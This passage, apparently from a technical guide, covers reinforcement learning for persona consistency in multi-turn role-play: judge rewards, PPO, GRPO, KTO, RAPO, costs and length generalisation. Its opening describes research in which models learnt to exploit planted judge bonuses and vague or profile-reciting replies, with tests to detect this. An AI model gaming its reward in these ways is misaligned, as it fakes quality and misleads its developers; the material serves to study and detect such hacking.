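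Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately induced reward hacking by adding 0.5 to a normal judge's score whenever a reply contained a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B in eight such set-ups, and in six it learnt to exploit the bonus. The total reward kept rising while the normal score levelled off or fell. On a test of health advice, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. Because the researchers planted the flaws, these results show what exploitation can do but not how often it would happen with an ordinary persona judge.

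The evidence on vague replies concerns how the judge scores them, not how the trained model behaves. In one conversation from Abdulhai and colleagues, an untrained model plays Anaís, a student from Chicago. She thanks her partner twice for his interest in her story and repeats, in slightly different words, that food brings people together. The judge gives her a score of 1.0. A model could therefore earn a high reward with vague replies, and one that already writes this way would need to change little to do so.

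Restating the profile can be right. In an example from CRPO, a character who has already mentioned that she gets no holidays hears that her work must be flexible. The trained model corrects this false assumption by having her answer, "I don't have any holidays." But a judge that scores single lines would also give her full marks for repeating it in the next five replies. A model can often restate its profile even before any reward encourages it, as Occhipinti and colleagues' untrained model did by quoting its biography.

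A developer can estimate which shortcut will appear first by multiplying how often the model produces each one before training by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) trained models against judges of maths answers and found that a model first exploited the flaw with the highest product. Suppose Marta's model writes vague replies 20% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of them, while it restates the profile 2% of the time and the judge accepts 95% of those replies. The products are 18% and 1.9%, so vagueness is the more urgent problem even though the judge is slightly better at catching it.

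This predicts only the first shortcut. In some runs, a flaw that the judge accepted more readily later replaced it, so the audit needs repeating during training. It is also harder to tell when the judge is wrong about persona replies than about maths answers, because a vague reply may have some merit, whereas the maths shortcuts were plainly worthless strings.

### Testing the judge

The tests below cost little compared with a failed training run. A developer should do the first four before training begins.

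1. Collect human labels that play no part in writing the judge's prompt. Give the annotators and the judge the same information, include lines from late in conversations, and report separately how many violations the judge misses and how many good lines it fails. Missed violations are the more dangerous error because training can exploit them. With 100 real violations, a measured catch rate of 80% is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. If only one line in ten is a violation, a random sample would need about 1,000 lines to contain that many, so it helps to search for likely violations.

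2. Plant violations, as in the test for line-to-line judges, but of the profile as well as of earlier remarks. The judge should pass each original line and fail the altered one. Also include legitimate changes, such as Marta's decision to take in a lodger, which the judge should pass.

3. Write replies that are consistent but useless. These should include empty thanks, recitations of the profile and good lines taken from a different conversation. If the judge passes them, the reward needs a further condition, such as a separate score for responsiveness.

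4. Score the same replies several times, with small changes to the wording of the judge's prompt. If a reply's score varies as much between readings as the scores of good and bad replies differ from each other, training will mostly reinforce noise.

5. During training, score a sample of replies with a second judge from a different model family, which never supplies the reward. If the reward rises while the second judge's score stalls, stop and read the highest-scoring replies. Add any that fooled the first judge to the test set, as Zhang and colleagues did with their chatbot's strange replies.

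The second judge can have the same biases as the first. When Wang and colleagues trained a model with the bonus for self-praise, its score for following instructions fell to 23.7, compared with 33.3 for the model trained without a bonus. Yet it scored higher on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses a model judge, with 10.5 against 8.5. Some new human labels are therefore necessary even with two judges.

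Abdulhai and colleagues evaluated their trained models mainly with the same measure and judge that supplied the reward. They also had people rate 30 lines from those models, 10 for each task. This is a useful check, but 30 lines are too few to reveal a shortcut that appears in one reply out of 20.

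## Running multi-turn reinforcement learning

Once a developer has a reward, they can use reinforcement learning to train the model on its own conversations. The model talks to a partner, a judge scores its responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Unlike supervised fine-tuning on good dialogues, this gives the model practice at continuing conversations that contain its own mistakes.

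### The training loop

Reinforcement learning has a few standard terms for this. The *state* is what the model has to go on, which here means the profile and the conversation so far. The *action* is the model's next reply, taken as a whole, and the *reward* is the judge's score for it. The *policy* is the model itself, seen as a rule for choosing an action in each state. The loop then runs as follows:

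1. The software picks a profile, such as Marta's, and a partner model to play Rui. The partner's weights stay fixed.
2. The two models talk for a set number of turns. Every line joins the history and so becomes part of the next state. The finished dialogue is one *rollout*.
3. The judge scores each of Marta's lines.
4. The software works out how much credit or blame each line deserves.
5. Training adjusts the weights slightly, so that lines with credit become more likely and lines with blame less likely.
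6. The updated model holds new conversations, and the loop starts again.

Step 6 makes this *online* reinforcement learning. Once Marta stops mentioning a flatmate, training moves on to the mistakes that remain in the new dialogues. *Offline* reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of scored dialogues. It takes less compute, but the set may contain many mistakes that the model no longer makes and lack the ones it has picked up since.

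### Credit across turns

A line can affect the conversation long after the model writes it, so its own score is not always the right measure of its value. The *return* $G_t$ adds the rewards of later lines, each reduced by a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$G_t = R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \dots$

Suppose Marta tells Rui, "We eat at eight in this house," then "My flatmate insists on it," and finally "I had the beans, as usual." The judge gives these lines 1, 0 and 1. With a discount of 0.9, the returns are

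$G_3 = 1, \qquad G_2 = 0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9, \qquad G_1 = 1 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 1 = 1.81$

The flatmate line has a positive return only because a good line follows it, so training on raw returns would make the flatmate line more likely. To avoid this, the software subtracts the expected return at that point in the conversation from the line's actual return. The difference is the line's *advantage*. The expected return usually comes from a second network, the *value function* or *critic*, which learns to predict returns during training.

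The table assumes that the critic expects every line to score 0.8.

| Line | Reward | Return | Expected return | Advantage, counting later rewards | Advantage, this line only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We eat at eight in this house." | 1 | 1.81 | 2.17 | −0.36 | 0.20 |
| "My flatmate insists on it." | 0 | 0.90 | 1.52 | −0.62 | −0.80 |
| "I had the beans, as usual." | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

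Counting later rewards gives the opening line part of the blame for the flatmate, which is reasonable here because "we" suggested that Marta shares the house. If she had opened with a remark about the weather, that blame would be noise that takes many dialogues to average out. PPO, the algorithm described next, commonly uses *generalised advantage estimation*, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. This method has a setting for choosing any point between the last two columns.

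The discount factor matters more as conversations get longer. At 0.9, a reward that arrives 20 of Marta's lines later counts for only 12% as much as an immediate one. At 0.99, it counts for 82% as much, but the return also includes much of the noise from the lines in between.

### Proximal policy optimisation

*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) limits how far one batch of dialogues can move the model. Schulman and colleagues introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), where they warn that maximising the objective without a limit would lead to excessively large updates. Training maximises the average of

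$\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\ 1-\epsilon,\ 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\right), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$

Here $s_t$ is the state, $y_t$ the reply and $A_t$ its advantage. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the reply's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest limit. Software for language models usually applies the formula to each token rather than to the whole reply.

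Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and one of Marta's lines has an advantage of 1. Raising its probability improves the objective only until the line is 1.2 times as likely as before. If the advantage is −1, lowering the probability improves the objective only until the ratio reaches 0.8. But if that line has become more likely, the minimum keeps the full penalty, so a ratio of 1.5 gives −1.5 rather than the clipped value of −1.2.

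Clipping helps when the judge is imperfect because it limits how much one mistakenly high score for a strange reply can change the model. The model can still learn to exploit the judge over many updates.

### Group relative policy optimisation

GRPO, which the last section introduced, needs no critic because it compares each reply with the others in its group. With $N$ replies, the objective is

$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\left(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\ 1-\epsilon,\ 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\right) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$

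The last term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Clipping limits each update, while this penalty discourages large cumulative changes during training.

GRPO saves memory by dropping the critic, but it is awkward to use across a long dialogue. If five copies of Marta begin the same conversation with Rui, their histories differ after the first line. By line 40, no two are answering the same message, so their replies are not comparable. A developer can score whole dialogues and give each line its dialogue's advantage, but this would reward a mistake, such as a remark about a flatmate, in an otherwise excellent conversation. The developer can instead stop at one point and have the model write several replies to the same history. This is more precise, but the model has to write several replies for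 each line.

There is little direct evidence on which algorithm works better for role-play. When Tang and colleagues tested CRPO, they also trained models with PPO. PPO raised Qwen3-8B's CharacterBench average to 3.901, slightly above the 3.829 it reached with ordinary GRPO. But PPO lowered the smaller Llama-3.2-3B's average from 3.681 to 3.517, and its engagement score fell from 3.320 to 2.405. A developer should therefore try an algorithm on the model they plan to train before paying for a long run.

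### Forerunners and offline training

Rewards for keeping a persona predate chat models. In *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference* (2019), Song, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to generate replies using rewards from a natural language inference classifier, which labels a reply as following from the persona, contradicting it or doing neither. Earlier systems had used such classifiers only to choose between existing replies.

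In *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Shea and Yu (2023) trained the model offline, using human labels that showed which replies contradicted the persona. Offline training needs no new conversations and no judge running alongside the model. It can also penalise bad replies, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning cannot do. Abdulhai and colleagues object that the small set of human labels limits how well the method scales and generalises.

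Their own experiment includes a newer offline method, *Kahneman-Tversky optimisation* (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024). It takes its name from two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains against losses. Whereas DPO needs two replies to the same context, KTO needs only one reply and a label, good or bad. As *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, it starts from the change in a reply's log-probability since training began:

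$u = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$

The loss is then

$L = \lambda_D\left[1 - \sigma(\beta(u - z_0))\right]$ for a good reply, and $L = \lambda_U\left[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - u))\right]$ for a bad one.

The reference point $z_0$ reflects how far the model has moved overall, and the two $\lambda$ values weight good and bad replies. If both $\lambda$ values are 1, $\beta$ is 0.1 and $z_0$ is 0, each loss starts at 0.5. If the log-probability of a good reply then rises by 10, its loss falls to 0.27.

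KTO suits persona training because it learns from individually labeled outputs, and a judge already labels lines one at a time. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO performed as well as or better than methods that use preference pairs, but they did not test it in long role-play conversations.

### Training a chat partner, a student and a patient

Abdulhai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to play a person chatting casually, a student and a mental health patient. In the casual chat, the person and a partner try to find something they have in common. The student has one of 27 learning styles and talks to a teacher who has a preferred way of teaching. The researchers chose this task partly because earlier work found that a simulated student was easily talked into a learning style that was easier to teach. The patient talks to a therapist whose prompt calls for gentle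 pressure and questions about contradictions. The partner, teacher and therapist stayed fixed during training.

The training data for each task had about 39,000 lines, half from each speaker, in conversations of 10, 20, 40 and 60 lines. Three untrained models generated the data: the same Llama model, Gemma with 2 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion. Supervised fine-tuning came first, and KTO and PPO then continued from the fine-tuned model. Both used prompt-to-line verdicts from the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge. The test used 40 new conversations, generated from 10 personas at the same four lengths.

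The table gives the average prompt-to-line consistency.

| Task | Baseline | Supervised fine-tuning | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Education | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
| Mental health | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

PPO scores highest in every task, but how much it adds varies widely. In casual chat, it added nothing measurable to supervised fine-tuning. When playing a patient, the fine-tuned model was less consistent than the original model, and PPO raised its score by 0.343. On their project page, Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning has a clear advantage when a task needs stable behaviour rather than just correct facts.

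Fine-tuning may have worked in casual chat because the data included dialogues from two models that were more consistent than Llama. Before training, Llama scored 0.619 in that task, while Gemma scored 0.871 and Mistral 0.955. Some of that consistency may reflect blander writing, since the researchers found Llama's dialogues much more diverse than Mistral's. But the presence of more consistent models in the data doesn't explain the result for the patient, where training on all three models' dialogues lowered Llama's score even though Gemma (0.665) and Mistral (0.863) had both scored above Llama (0.657).

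A larger model would have solved two of the three tasks without further training. In samples of 30 conversations, an off-the-shelf 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.974 in casual chat and 0.946 in education, but only 0.639 as a patient. Qwen3-32B scored 0.989, 0.973 and 0.459 on the same tasks. The patient task is therefore the best reason to use reinforcement learning, because neither a larger model nor supervised fine-tuning helped with it.

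The baseline was also stronger than a system prompt alone. When generating dialogues, the researchers reminded the models to stay in their roles and regenerated a line if a model forgot its role. PPO therefore outperformed at least some prompting remedies. The experiment does not show whether the trained model could stay in its role without the reminders.

KTO started from the fine-tuned model and made it much worse in two tasks, which is harder to explain. Offline training on other models' lines may have taught Llama little about its own mistakes, or the labels may have been too noisy. A developer who sees such a result should first check that the labels are not reversed. In the printed conversations, YES marks a contradiction in casual chat and education but a consistent line in the patient task. The printed patient scores are correct, so this is not evidence of an error, but mixing the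 two conventions could easily reverse a set of labels.

### What "over 55%" means

In their abstract, Abdulhai and colleagues write that their method reduces inconsistency by over 55%. The scores allow two different calculations. One divides the gain in consistency by the original consistency. The other divides the fall in inconsistency by the original inconsistency, where inconsistency is 1 minus the score. For casual chat, they give

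$\frac{0.981 - 0.619}{0.619} = 58.5\%, \qquad \frac{0.381 - 0.019}{0.381} = 95.0\%$

| Task | Rise in consistency | Cut in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 58.5% | 95% |
| Education | 20.6% | 97% |
| Mental health | 37.6% | 72% |

The paper's results section reports the first-column figures as PPO's gains over the baseline, so "over 55%" appears to describe the rise in consistency in casual chat, the largest of the three gains. The figure is too low for every task if it is read as the drop in inconsistency.

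But the comparison with the original model also includes the effect of the supervised fine-tuning that came before PPO. Compared with the fine-tuned model, PPO cut inconsistency by about 5% in casual chat, 97% in education and 78% in the patient task. The 5% is a difference of 0.001 in the score, which is far too small to be meaningful with 40 conversations.

### Scores by length

The scores at each length show where the model was actually drifting. The lengths count lines by both speakers.

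| Task | Lines | Baseline | Supervised fine-tuning | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 10 | 0.488 | 0.980 | – | 0.980 |
| Casual chat | 20 | 0.609 | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.980 |
| Casual chat | 40 | 0.665 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.970 |
| Casual chat | 60 | 0.714 | 0.977 | 0.962 | 0.993 |
| Education | 10 | 0.848 | 0.760 | 0.540 | 0.990 |
| Education | 20 | 0.798 | 0.825 | 0.510 | 1.000 |
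| Education | 40 | 0.823 | 0.903 | 0.497 | 0.997 |
| Education | 60 | 0.829 | 0.817 | 0.627 | 0.990 |
| Mental health | 10 | 0.738 | 0.673 | 0.580 | 0.953 |
| Mental health | 20 | 0.680 | 0.573 | 0.380 | 0.900 |
| Mental health | 40 | 0.638 | 0.473 | 0.225 | 0.884 |
| Mental health | 60 | 0.571 | 0.523 | 0.170 | 0.877 |

In casual chat, the original model's score rose as conversations got longer. It mostly failed by contradicting the profile early on, as when Ethan gave the wrong home and job in his first line. The large improvement from training on this task therefore came mostly from starting correctly, not from resisting drift. In education, the original model's score hardly changed with conversation length.

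Only the patient drifted steadily. Abdulhai and colleagues write that PPO's consistency remains stable or improves as dialogues get longer, but in the patient task it fell at every step, from 0.953 to 0.877. That drop was less than half the original model's.

These figures are averages over whole conversations, so they don't show how the last lines compare with the first. If the 60-line conversations began like the shorter ones, subtraction gives a rough score for each stretch.

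| Lines | Original patient | Patient after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 11–20 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 21–40 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 41–60 | 0.44 | 0.86 |

On this estimate, the trained patient got worse early and then held steady, while the original kept declining. With 40 test conversations spread over four lengths, the later estimates for PPO are uncertain by 0.1 or more. Scoring each stretch directly would be much more reliable, and the judge's verdicts on single lines already provide the data.

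### Weaknesses of the test

Training and testing used the same measure and kind of judge, so part of the gain could come from lines that this judge in particular scores highly. The researchers say their small human check supports the improvement, but they give no separate figures for it. Separate ratings of the patient's adaptivity were low, so high consistency did not guarantee a good patient.

The test conversations were new, but the personas came from the existing set. The model may have learnt some of those ten characters during training, especially in education, where there were only 27. A developer who wants a model to play any character should keep some profiles out of the training data and test on those.

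The baseline scores match those from the researchers' earlier and larger set of dialogues, so the original and trained models probably did not play the same characters in the same numbers. This is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one for the patient, but it makes small differences harder to trust.

It is also unclear how much of the training was multi-turn. The main text describes the loop above, in which the model generates full dialogues and the judge scores each turn. According to the appendix, the data trains the model to predict the next line from a scenario, a background and the conversation so far. If PPO started from those stored histories and stopped after one reply, the model never had to continue a conversation after its own mistakes during training, and rewards for later lines could not influence how it learned to write earlier ones.

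The two descriptions could both be true, for example if next-line prediction applies only to the supervised stage. Anyone who wants to repeat the work should check the released code for three things:

- whether the partner answers each new line before the next update
- how the reward for one line enters the advantages of earlier ones
- which model the code loads, since the main text names Llama 3.1 and the appendix Llama 3

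The researchers had to extend the training software, OpenRLHF, to handle multi-turn rollouts and rewards for each turn. OpenRLHF now supports multi-turn training through the same pipeline as single-turn training, so a new project should need less custom code.

### Credit within a reply

Training can also credit the wrong words within a single line. Suppose Marta says, "Well, that's life. Beans again." If the reply scores well, GRPO reinforces "that's life", which almost anyone could say, as strongly as "Beans again". *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models produced more and more of these stock phrases while their rewards rose. To address this, the paper introduces *role-aware policy optimisation* (RAPO), which changes how much each token counts in GRPO.

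It looks for tokens that depend on the profile by running the model on each reply twice, with the profile and without it. At each position it compares the *entropy* of the two predictions, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token:

$H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v), \qquad d_t = H(p_t^{\text{without}}) - H(p_t^{\text{with}})$

Suppose four dishes are equally likely to come next without the profile, which gives an entropy of 1.39. With the profile, "beans" has a probability of 0.9 and the other three share the rest equally, which gives 0.43. The difference is 0.95, so the profile clearly matters here.

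A token with a difference smaller than 0.1 in either direction keeps a weight of 1. With the settings that Xu and colleagues used, the weight of any other token is

$w_t = 1 + \min(|d_t|,\ 0.2)$ if the reply's advantage is positive or zero, and $w_t = 1 - \min(|d_t|,\ 0.1)$ if it is negative.

"Beans" therefore counts 20% more in a good reply and 10% less in a bad one. The lighter penalty is meant to stop the model from dropping a character's distinctive words because of an unrelated fault in the same reply. In a sample of 100 examples, about half of all tokens passed the threshold of 0.1, and about a third reached 0.2, where the extra weight peaks.

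Entropy can miss a change in which word the model predicts, as the researchers acknowledge. If the model is 90% sure of "steak" without the profile and 90% sure of "beans" with it, the two entropies can be identical. RAPO would then treat "beans" as generic, even though it is the word most specific to Marta.

Xu and colleagues also have the model reason in three steps before it replies. It works out what is happening in the scene, then how the character feels and how much of that to show, and finally what the character wants to do. A Qwen3 judge with 30 billion parameters scores both the reasoning and the reply. The table shows results on CoSER, a role-play benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The GRPO and RAPO versions both include the reasoning steps.

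| Model | CoSER measure | Before training | GRPO | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Average | 42.11 | 45.42 | 47.87 |
| Qwen3-4B | Character fidelity | 35.72 | 34.64 | 39.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Average | 41.31 | 45.82 | 47.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Character fidelity | 37.42 | 34.45 | 37.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Average | 31.69 | 43.32 | 44.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Character fidelity | 30.22 | 35.08 | 33.99 |

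RAPO has the best average for all three models, but the evidence that it keeps them closer to the character is mixed. GRPO lowered fidelity in both Qwen models, and for Qwen2.5-7B, RAPO only returned it to its starting level. For Llama, GRPO gave higher fidelity than RAPO.

The researchers highlight RAPO's 39% advantage over GRPO on a measure of behaviour, one of five measures of character consistency in the Chinese benchmark CharacterEval. But averaged over all five, GRPO scores slightly higher, at 3.20 to RAPO's 3.14.

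People preferred RAPO's role-play overall. Five PhD candidates compared conversations from 20 scenarios for each model, and RAPO won 70% of comparisons with the untrained models and 55 to 60% of those with other reinforcement learning methods. These results are also more convincing because training and testing used different judges.

In the experiments, the entropy of the model's predictions fell steadily towards zero under ordinary GRPO, so its replies to the same context would have become more and more alike, leaving GRPO little to compare within each group. RAPO kept entropy up, but only with the lighter penalty for role-specific words. When the researchers removed that part, entropy fell again, and when they doubled it, entropy roughly tripled before settling. In any GRPO run, plotting entropy next to the reward takes almost no extra work and can show early on that replies are losing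 variety.

### Whole dialogues or single replies

RAPO trains on single replies. Xu and colleagues took 30,000 examples from existing role-play datasets, cut each conversation off at a random point and had the model write five alternative replies at that point. The model learns to respond at many stages of a conversation, but its training doesn't include what happens after its reply.

Other role-play methods also train on single replies. Tang and colleagues reward individual replies to a given context in both Character-R1 and CRPO. Ye and colleagues compare 16 replies to the same message, and Meta's chat model wrote only the next reply to each stored history. Among the role-play studies described here, only Abdulhai and colleagues say they trained on whole dialogues, and their appendix leaves this in doubt.

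Training on single replies can still teach a model a good deal about long conversations, because the histories can be long and include the model's own lapses, as with preference pairs. But the reward covers only that one reply. "We eat at eight in this house" would score 1, with no penalty if it led the model to act like a flatmate in later turns.

Training on whole dialogues should help when early lines cause later failures. For example, a simulated patient who admits to feeling slightly better may, as a result, be cured ten turns later. None of these role-play studies tested this by training the same model on whole dialogues and on single replies with the same reward. The earlier comparison on tutoring and document editing gave mixed results and suggested that live conversations help only if the simulated partner is realistic. A developer could begin by training on single replies to the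 model's own recent conversations, which takes less compute, and move to whole dialogues if the late turns remain weak.

### Compute costs

Abdulhai and colleagues report how long each stage took for one task on Nvidia H100 or H200 data-centre GPUs. Multiplying the time by the number of GPUs gives the compute used in GPU-hours.

| Stage | Time | Chips | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating and scoring 1,200 conversations | 2–3 days | 2 | 96–144 |
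| Supervised fine-tuning | 30 minutes | At least 2 | 1 |
| KTO | 5 hours | At least 2 | 10 |
| PPO | 10 hours | 3 H200s or 5 H100s | 30–50 |

Data generation took more GPU time than either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with PPO. Data generation included scoring the dialogues with more than one consistency measure, so a developer who needs only prompt-to-line scores could spend less. Together, the three stages took about 127 to 195 GPU-hours for each task. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, one successful run would cost roughly $380 to $590, excluding failed attempts and human labels.

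The judge makes up much of the cost of PPO. It occupied two of the three H200s or two of the five H100s, because it had almost nine times as many parameters as the model in training. A smaller judge would save money if it passed the same tests. Xu and colleagues used two of their eight GPUs for the judge and the rest for training, and 100 training steps took about 24 hours, or 192 GPU-hours. RAPO's second pass over each reply adds to the compute required.

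Training costs rise faster than conversation length. Doubling a conversation doubles the number of lines to write and judge, and if the judge reads the whole history with every line, the text it processes roughly quadruples.

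## Testing conversations longer than those trained on

A model shows *length generalisation* if it keeps its profile in conversations longer than any it was trained on. Good scores at the trained lengths do not prove this. Abdulhai and colleagues trained and tested on the same four lengths, so their results cannot show whether their models would keep their profiles after line 60.

Two invented models playing Marta show how much a short test can hide. Let $a$ be the chance that a model in character breaks character on its next line, and $b$ the chance that a model out of character returns on its next line. If the model starts in character, the expected share of conversations still in character after $n$ of its lines is

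$s_n = \frac{b}{a+b} + \frac{a}{a+b}(1-a-b)^n$

Model A has $a = 0.02$ and $b = 0.18$. Model B breaks character half as often, with $a = 0.01$, but never returns.

| Turns | Marta's lines | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 80 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 160 | 80 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

At 20 turns the two models look equally good, but by 160 turns Model A is in character twice as often as the other. A real model could do worse than either, because lapses may become more common once a conversation runs longer than those it was trained on.

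Judging a claim about length requires knowing how long both the training and test conversations were. Meta's researchers wrote that Ghost Attention works until the context window is full, but they tested it only up to round 20. MiniMax's 100-turn benchmark would be evidence that M2-her generalises to longer conversations only if its training dialogues were shorter than 100 turns.

### Turns, tokens, distance and new material

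A longer conversation usually has more turns, more tokens and a greater distance between the profile and the latest reply, and these can cause different problems. Each extra turn gives the model another chance to depart from the profile and another of its own replies to imitate. Extra tokens compete for the model's attention, even if they all arrive in one long message. Greater distance can reduce the profile's influence if the model makes less use of text far back in the context. A test may also introduce new profiles or topics, which can cause failures at any length.

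Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, tested the effect of distance separately from that of total length. They wrote conversation histories for 100 invented users, each with ten preferences that emerge during the conversation, such as a liking for traditional inns. The user then asks a question, such as where to stay in Japan, and a model judge scores the answer from 1 to 5 for awareness of the preference, agreement with it and general usefulness. The researchers tested seven models, none specially trained for the task.

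Adding unrelated conversations to the histories increased their length in steps from about 2,000 tokens to 142,000, and the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini fell significantly at every step. Two versions of the history were 142,000 tokens long. One spread the unrelated text among the user's own conversations, and the other put 105,000 tokens of it at the end, just before the question. Both models did significantly worse on the second version.

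Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no significant decline at any step, but it started well below GPT-5 on open questions. It probably used the preferences so little that its score had little room to fall.

Guo and colleagues also found that models did worse on new topics, where they had to infer a user's preferences from ones the user had expressed. For instance, someone who buys cruelty-free cosmetics may also want eco-friendly cleaning products. A reminder helped, but the GPT-5 models still scored lower on inferred preferences with a reminder than on expressed preferences without one.

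### How far untrained models get

A trained model has to do better than an untrained one at the same conversation length. *SEQUOR* (2026) measured how well models follow users' constraints over 50 turns. In the part that combined everything, most models' accuracy was below 60% by turn 50, although the context length should not have been a problem.

*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a task closer to role-play. A model narrates an interactive story based on a film, while another model plays a character who tries to derail the plot. For example, if the only key is inside a locked room, the character might insist on having taken it yesterday. After every round, an auditor model checks the narration against a list of established facts and plot rules, and the run ends at the first confirmed conflict.

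Six models each narrated 100 stories of up to 100 rounds. GPT-5.2 did best, but only 42% of its runs lasted 20 rounds without a conflict. Of all 600 runs, 3.5% reached round 100 without one.

A survival curve falls even if the model is no more likely to fail late than early, so a drop this large does not by itself show drift. At a constant failure rate, 42% survival after 20 rounds means a 4.2% risk of failure in each round, and the average run would last about 23 rounds. GPT-5.2's average was 33, so its failures became less frequent later. The stories that lasted longest may have been the easiest, so this does not mean the model improved.

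A narrator can also avoid contradictions by letting very little happen. GPT-5.2 got through only 9.9% of the plot on average, while DeepSeek-V3.2 got through 15.4% in runs less than half as long. Tests of how long a narrator lasts without contradicting itself should therefore also report how much of the plot it covers.

With a cooperative player, GPT-4o-mini's average run lengthened from 22 rounds to 46, and 19 runs reached the limit instead of 3. Adding a memory system that summarises the story reduced the share of runs with broken plot rules from 26% to 4%, but increased the share in which the narrator failed to respond properly to the player's action from 13% to 38%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the summaries lost the details of what the player had done.

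### Fine-tuning across a gap

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that the length of the training examples matters. In its benchmark, PrefEval, a user states a preference, such as disliking jazz, and after some unrelated chats asks what to do in New Orleans. Following a user's preference is closely related to keeping a specified persona, because both require the model to apply an early statement much later.

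PrefEval fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 80% of its 20 topics and tested it on the rest. As in Ghost Attention, the model learnt from replies it had written when given a reminder of the preference. The training conversations had 0, 5 or 10 rounds of unrelated chat between the preference and the question. Models trained with 10 rounds followed preferences across a gap of 70 rounds much better than those trained with fewer.

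The fine-tuned model also outperformed the best method without training, which retrieved the five most relevant earlier rounds and showed them to the model again. The table gives the untrained model's accuracy, averaged over all 20 topics.

| Untrained Mistral 7B | 10-round gap | 70-round gap |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 17.4% | 9.8% |
| Reminder to follow the preference | 89.6% | 46.2% |
| Five retrieved rounds | 91.0% | 73.0% |

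Zhao and colleagues only plot the fine-tuned model's results at these lengths, but they give exact scores for a related test. They had trained the model only on preferences that users stated outright. In this test, users revealed a preference indirectly, and five unrelated rounds of conversation followed.

| Topic | How the user revealed the preference | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
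| Restaurants | Mentioned it in passing | 1.8% | 55.4% |
| Restaurants | Chose between options | 3.6% | 14.3% |
| Hotels | Mentioned it in passing | 14.8% | 74.1% |
| Hotels | Chose between options | 11.1% | 51.9% |

The model got better at finding and using early information, but this result is weaker evidence about drift. The model wrote only the final reply, so its mistakes could not accumulate, and nothing in the unrelated chats conflicted with the preference. Turns, tokens and distance also grew together, from about 3,000 tokens for 10 rounds to 23,000 for 70.

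The preference normally came at the start of the conversation, so the model may partly have learnt to rely on that position. That would help it follow a system prompt but not remember something a user mentioned at turn 50. When the researchers moved the preference to the middle of a 100-round conversation, two Claude 3 models that hadn't been given this training followed it much less often.

A stronger model may not need this training. With a reminder, OpenAI's o1-preview followed 98% of restaurant preferences after both 10 and 300 rounds.

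To find out what training had changed, the researchers measured the share of the model's attention that went to the preference while it wrote its answer. This share consistently rose in 100 examples from unseen topics, with a largest increase of 4.97%. But attention doesn't fully explain how well a model follows preferences, because the untrained model's attention looked similar for direct and indirect preferences, even though indirect ones were harder to follow.

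*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which a small Qwen model had to answer only in French for eight rounds. Increasing the model's attention to the system prompt raised the share of conversations entirely in French from 78% to as much as 91%, but each condition had only 32 conversations, so the increase could be due to chance. In a separate test of long single replies, the extra attention made the model much more likely to write about the instruction.

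Training on short examples can sometimes be enough for longer conversations. *DIAL* (2026) describes a steering method trained only on single replies that maintained a concept through ten-round conversations better than a prompt given once at the start. But the method adds the concept to the model's activations at every token, so, unlike the prompt, the concept doesn't get further away as the conversation grows.

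### Role-play beyond the training length

*OSPD* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested a role-play model in conversations longer than its training dialogues. The method uses two copies of Qwen2.5-7B: a student given a character summary of about 100 tokens, and a teacher given a full profile of about 2,000. The student talks to a simulated user. At each word of the student's reply, the teacher computes how likely each possible word is, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student is therefore trained on its own conversations without needing a reward.

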